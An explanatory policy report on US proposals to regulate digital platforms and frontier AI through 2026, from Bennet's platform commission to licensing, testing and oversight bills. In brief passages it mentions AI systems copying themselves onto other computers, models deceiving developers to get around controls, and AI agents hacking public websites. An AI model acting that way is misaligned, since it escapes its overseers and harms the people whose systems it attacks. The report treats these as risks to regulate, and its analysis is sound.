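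The limit on party membership would not fill the gap, because the bill lets three commissioners conduct business. A president could dismiss the two from the other party, and the remaining three could carry on. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with stricter quorum or voting rules. If Bennet's bill required four commissioners, for example, dismissing both opponents would stop the commission from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement. However, a few vacancies could also leave it unable to act.

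Under the bill, vacancies do not limit the remaining commissioners' powers, "except as provided in section 9(e)" on repealing earlier rules. Section 9 has no subsection (e), so the bill seems to have once had another safeguard.

*Slaughter* changes less for Gillibrand's agency, because the president could already dismiss its director at will. It also means that an FTC enforcing a law such as ADPPA would answer to the president. The president's power of dismissal is now about the same under all three designs.

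### Objections to a platform commission

A regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem known as capture. Bennet's Code Council would give companies a formal role in drafting their own rules through six seats, at least three of them reserved for the largest platforms. In TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*, Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University raised the related objection that the industry could outspend almost any public body. He suggested making platforms more transparent so that competitors could report each other's misconduct.

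The bill has some defences against capture. Companies would hold only a third of the council's seats, the other members generally could not have a financial interest in the industry, and the council's proposals would be binding only if the commission approved them. After five years, an independent panel would advise Congress on whether to keep the commission. These precautions are sensible, but they do not address Van Alstyne's point about money, because the commission's largest planned budget, $500 million a year, is small compared with what the biggest platforms can spend on lawyers and engineers.

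Much of the commission's jurisdiction would also overlap with that of the FTC and the Justice Department. In *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), Bennet's office argued that both agencies cover the whole economy, lack technical staff and mostly react to individual cases, while the sector needs rules set in advance. The bill requires the commission to sign cooperation agreements with both agencies, and all three to consult one another. This would reduce duplication but, as with Gillibrand's bill, would not prevent it.

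The bill is clearer about mergers. The commission would review deals involving systemically important platforms and send a recommendation to the FTC and the Justice Department, which would have to give it "substantial weight". The two agencies could block a deal that conflicted with the commission's other purposes even if it broke no antitrust law.

Conservatives objected most strongly to the commission's possible power over speech. *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency*, an article in the partisan outlet The Blaze, presented the bill as a plan to regulate "speech and behavior online". The bill does not expressly let the commission order a platform to remove a lawful post. But it lists disinformation and hate speech among the harms of platforms, and it lets the commission require reports on "harmful content" without defining the term. A platform might remove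 more posts to make its reports look better.

Bennet's bill cites the First Amendment, exempts news organizations and makes a diversity of viewpoints one of the commission's goals. Those assurances were more convincing when commissioners seemed likely to have some protection from being fired by the president. After *Slaughter*, a president who disliked how a platform treated political posts could replace commissioners who refused to act against the platform.

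Many Republicans did not want another agency, and Axios called the proposal a tough sell to them. At a Brookings panel in the autumn of 2023, Welch responded that large technology companies affect people "whether you're from a red state or a blue state", according to TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*. Bennet's bill never gained a Republican sponsor.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a rival bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (S. 2597), on July 27, 2023. It would also have created a commission for online platforms, responsible for competition, privacy, consumer protection and national security. Warren and Graham wrote many duties into the bill, while Bennet left most to later rules. Their bill would also have required the dominant platforms to hold a federal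 licence, which the commission could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. The licence was for the company, so a dominant platform would not have needed separate permission to release a new AI model. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and advanced no further.

### The AI Insight Forums

By the autumn of 2023, senators had proposed several plans for a technology regulator but had not agreed on whether to create one. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, held a series of private meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

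They held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, catastrophic risks and national security. More than 150 people took part. The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology executives with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Other senators could attend, but the organizers kept out the press and the public. Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, criticized the secrecy.

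At that first meeting, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The participants also discussed creating a new agency but did not agree on one. Musk told reporters afterwards that AI needed a "referee", while others preferred to work through existing bodies.

Bennet tried to turn this general agreement into support for his plan. In a September 19 letter to Schumer, Bennet (2023) wrote that the moment "requires a new federal agency" and offered his commission, with its powers to investigate, make rules and impose penalties, as the model. The next day, his office's *After Senate AI Forum, Bennet Calls for New Independent Regulator* (2023) referred to a "growing consensus" for such a body. The letter, however, described agreement on the need for a regulatory framework and presented the agency as Bennet's own view.

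The following January, Graham, Warren and Welch joined Bennet in a second letter to Schumer. They argued in *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024) that the companies behind the harms of social media were about to profit from AI as well. In their view, a law on AI alone would miss the larger problem, and dividing the work among existing agencies would leave gaps for companies to exploit. The four senators did not choose between their two bills.

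Schumer and his three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for Senate committees. It proposed no new regulator. They wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply effectively to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps in them. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law without saying who should enforce it, and called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI research and development. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require frontier models to be tested before release.

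The AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and other advocacy groups responded to the roadmap with a "shadow report" accusing the senators of favouring industry by proposing specific sums for innovation but only vague suggestions for protecting the public. The criticism is partly justified, since the roadmap gave a figure for spending but left nearly every question about regulation to the committees. The senators could fairly reply that a document needing the support of two Republicans was unlikely to endorse a new agency.

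### What became of Bennet's bill

Bennet's first bill died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act* (2022). The second went to the same committee on the day he introduced it, and LegiScan lists no later action. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Bennet does not appear to have reintroduced it in 2025 or 2026.

He spent part of that time running for governor of Colorado. He lost the Democratic primary to Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, on June 30, 2026, the day after the Court decided *Slaughter* (Paul, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*, 2026). Weiser had endorsed the first commission bill in 2022, calling it "an important step" towards federal oversight. Bennet's Senate term runs until January 2029, so he could still revive the proposal.

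## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan and the AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026

A licensing agency would approve AI models before release, which neither Gillibrand's agency nor Bennet's commission would have done. The idea reached the Senate on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that broke the agency's safety standards. He also suggested outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers.

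Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted an agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Hawley also had doubts about an agency. He said that agencies usually end up captured by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Four months later, he and Blumenthal proposed creating a regulator and also letting people sue.

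### The 2023 framework

The two senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023. The roughly one-page outline had no definitions, penalties, budget or dates, so Congress could not have enacted it as it stood. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require a licence for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, control the quality and use of its data, and report adverse incidents.

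An independent oversight body would run the scheme and could audit any company seeking a licence. It would also keep a public database of models and serious incidents, and report on AI's effects on employment. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to prevent the regulatory capture that Hawley feared.

The outline uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. It also does not say whether a company would need one licence for its whole business or a new one for each model. A licence for the whole business would resemble a restaurant's, while licensing each model would be far more demanding, like the approval of a new drug. The senators did not say when the body could refuse or revoke a licence, although Altman had included revocation in his proposal.

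The framework went further on liability than Gillibrand's bills, which do not let individuals sue. It would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other recognised harms. The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

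### The general-purpose model and the hiring tool

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, the developer of a new general-purpose model would clearly need a licence if the model were at least as capable as GPT-4. The developer would have to test the model before deployment even if no personal data was used to train it, which fills the largest gap in Gillibrand's bill. It would also have to disclose essential information about the training data and the model's limitations, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model.

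The firm that scores 60,000 job applicants would probably not need a licence if it bought the software, though its vendor might, because the requirement applies to companies that develop models. The outline doesn't mention hiring, but rejecting someone for a job could easily count as a high-risk use.

The firm would have its own duties as a company deploying AI in a "consequential" situation. It would have to tell applicants that software was helping to decide, and a rejected applicant could apparently demand a human review, though the sentence creating that right is ungrammatical and doesn't specify who holds it. The reviews could be a burden. If the software rejected 50,000 people, all of them asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take four full-time employees about a year.

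### Objections to licensing

Critics argued that licences would protect the companies that already had the best models. OpenAI and Microsoft, which could easily afford the lawyers and testing, both supported licensing in 2023. That year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that licensing would concentrate the market further and that falling training costs would make it hard to enforce. Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly every small company. A start-up building on someone else's model would be exempt, but one trying to overtake OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

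Open models raise a different difficulty because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer cannot reliably report incidents or withdraw it. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta in June 2023 about the leak of its LLaMA model. Because a release cannot be undone, there is a good argument for testing models beforehand, but an American licence could not stop a developer in China from publishing a comparable model.

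The word "sophisticated" also needed a definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a licensing body would first have to define safety, responsibility and the harms that companies must prevent. GPT-4 was a poor standard for a lasting law because ordinary models soon surpassed it. Congress could instead set a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training or the developer's revenue. Numbers are easier to check, but better training methods can produce a dangerous model below a computing threshold, and a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could stay below a revenue threshold.

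### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Blumenthal's detailed bill took two years longer than he had hoped. In the meantime, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties proposed putting a regulator in the Commerce Department. Romney introduced their bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), on December 19, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

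Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, run a programme to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design.

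A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Under Gillibrand's bill, $1 million a day is the maximum fine for a knowing violation.

But the bill would not create a licensing system. It sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the department's tests showed that it could run a cyberattack unaided. Within about a year, the department would report its findings to Congress and recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also study options, including nationalization, for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The bill omits the framework's protections for people subject to high-risk uses, so it would not help the rejected job applicant.

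The sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. The senators wrote to congressional leaders that groups of AI agents had been hacking into public websites and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress left for its election recess without holding a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the recess.

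### Where the regulator sits and whether it can block a model

Other members of Congress made stronger proposals in the second half of 2026. These proposals differ most in who would regulate AI and what that regulator could stop.

| Proposal | Regulator | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Only if the developer does not comply |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of AI | Bans superintelligence outright |
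| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Undecided in September | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Yes, because every release of an advanced model needs approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Yes, with emergency orders as well |

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the most restrictive of these bills on September 23, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Their bill would ban superintelligence, so Congress would make the most important decision itself. The ban would still need a workable test for when a system in development had become superintelligent.

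John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was negotiating a narrower bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. No text was public when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have. Although Cruz was part of these talks, he blocked a bill that month to create an AI Safety Board.

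The other three bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already has a small team that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so a regulator there could start sooner than a new agency. But the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will. The 2023 framework called for an independent body, which none of these bills would create. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not have protected such a body's leaders from dismissal anyway.

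Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has worked on the FRONTIER Act the longest, introduced the first version with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. This official would receive incident reports, write a limited set of rules and license private organisations to check the work of developers, who would not need licences themselves.

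The July bill defined a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. An earlier draft had given companies 15 days to report one. The bill cut that to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay also noted that the regulator could see much more than it could act on. Trahan's revised version adds the power to block dangerous models. She was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not joined the new bill.

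Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, came closest to the original licensing idea with the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a company must get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff's September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had praised proposals to place independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them.

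The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause damage before any customer sees it, as in the OpenAI break-in that Gillibrand cited in her August letter. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

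CAISI could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They judge the bill the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which would mean December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

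All three would cover the general-purpose model if it were advanced enough, and a Commerce official could hold back a model that failed its tests. But they are written for frontier models, so privacy and civil rights law would still govern the hiring tool. The licensing idea became much more detailed and much narrower between 2023 and 2026.

### Voluntary commitments

President Trump has preferred agreements with AI companies. In June 2026 he signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release. In August Gillibrand complained about confusion over how the order worked, according to her office. On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

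Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The best argument for this approach is its speed. The companies are to have auditors three months after the signing, while most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect a year and a half after enactment. A voluntary standard is also easier to correct if it is badly designed. Johnson made the more familiar economic argument that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and Trump warned that strict regulation could bankrupt the industry.

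Companies can abandon voluntary commitments when they become expensive. On September 16, before the accord, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

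Some companies wanted milder legislation. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft, but it suggests why a company's call for regulation should be judged by the text it proposes.

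### The dispute over state laws

Companies have wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws more consistently than they have wanted anything else from it. The Senate rejected an early attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to achieve something similar with an executive order in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to evaluate those laws.

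The order also told the department to withhold some money under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with burdensome AI laws, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains. But a president cannot repeal state laws, which remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

Obernolte and Trahan tried to write a compromise. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, such as a law against biased hiring software. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have replaced California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal rules would have replaced the frontier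 safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable point about frontier models, because a developer sells the same model in every state. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte said a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. Brad Carson, ARI's president, replied that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. He also argued that states had protected people while Congress stalled, and Congress's record on privacy supports that argument.

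His position has since gained support. None of the three Commerce Department bills would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" when her office published the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy welcomed that it would let Utah set its own safeguards. But the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws, so the Senate has yet to settle whether to preempt them.

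### A select committee and the next Congress

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and by November 2026 their senators were debating how to regulate AI quickly. One senator proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu of California had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to his party's leaders before the election.

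A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. It could bring together work that several permanent committees now share. The House sent the first FRONTIER Act to two committees, and Blumenthal and Hawley developed their framework in a Senate committee. But a select committee can usually only investigate and recommend unless the chamber lets it approve bills. If it had to send its conclusions back to the permanent committees, as happened with the 2024 roadmap from Schumer's forums, it could add a stage instead of saving time. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.

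None of the proposals has come close to that point. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The full Senate has not voted on the Risk Evaluation Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the July version after it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. On September 1, however, Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

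Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, so he will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress a month later. The change of Congress matters less for the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors published the text on December 2 as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. They were still asking for comments in the weeks before its release.
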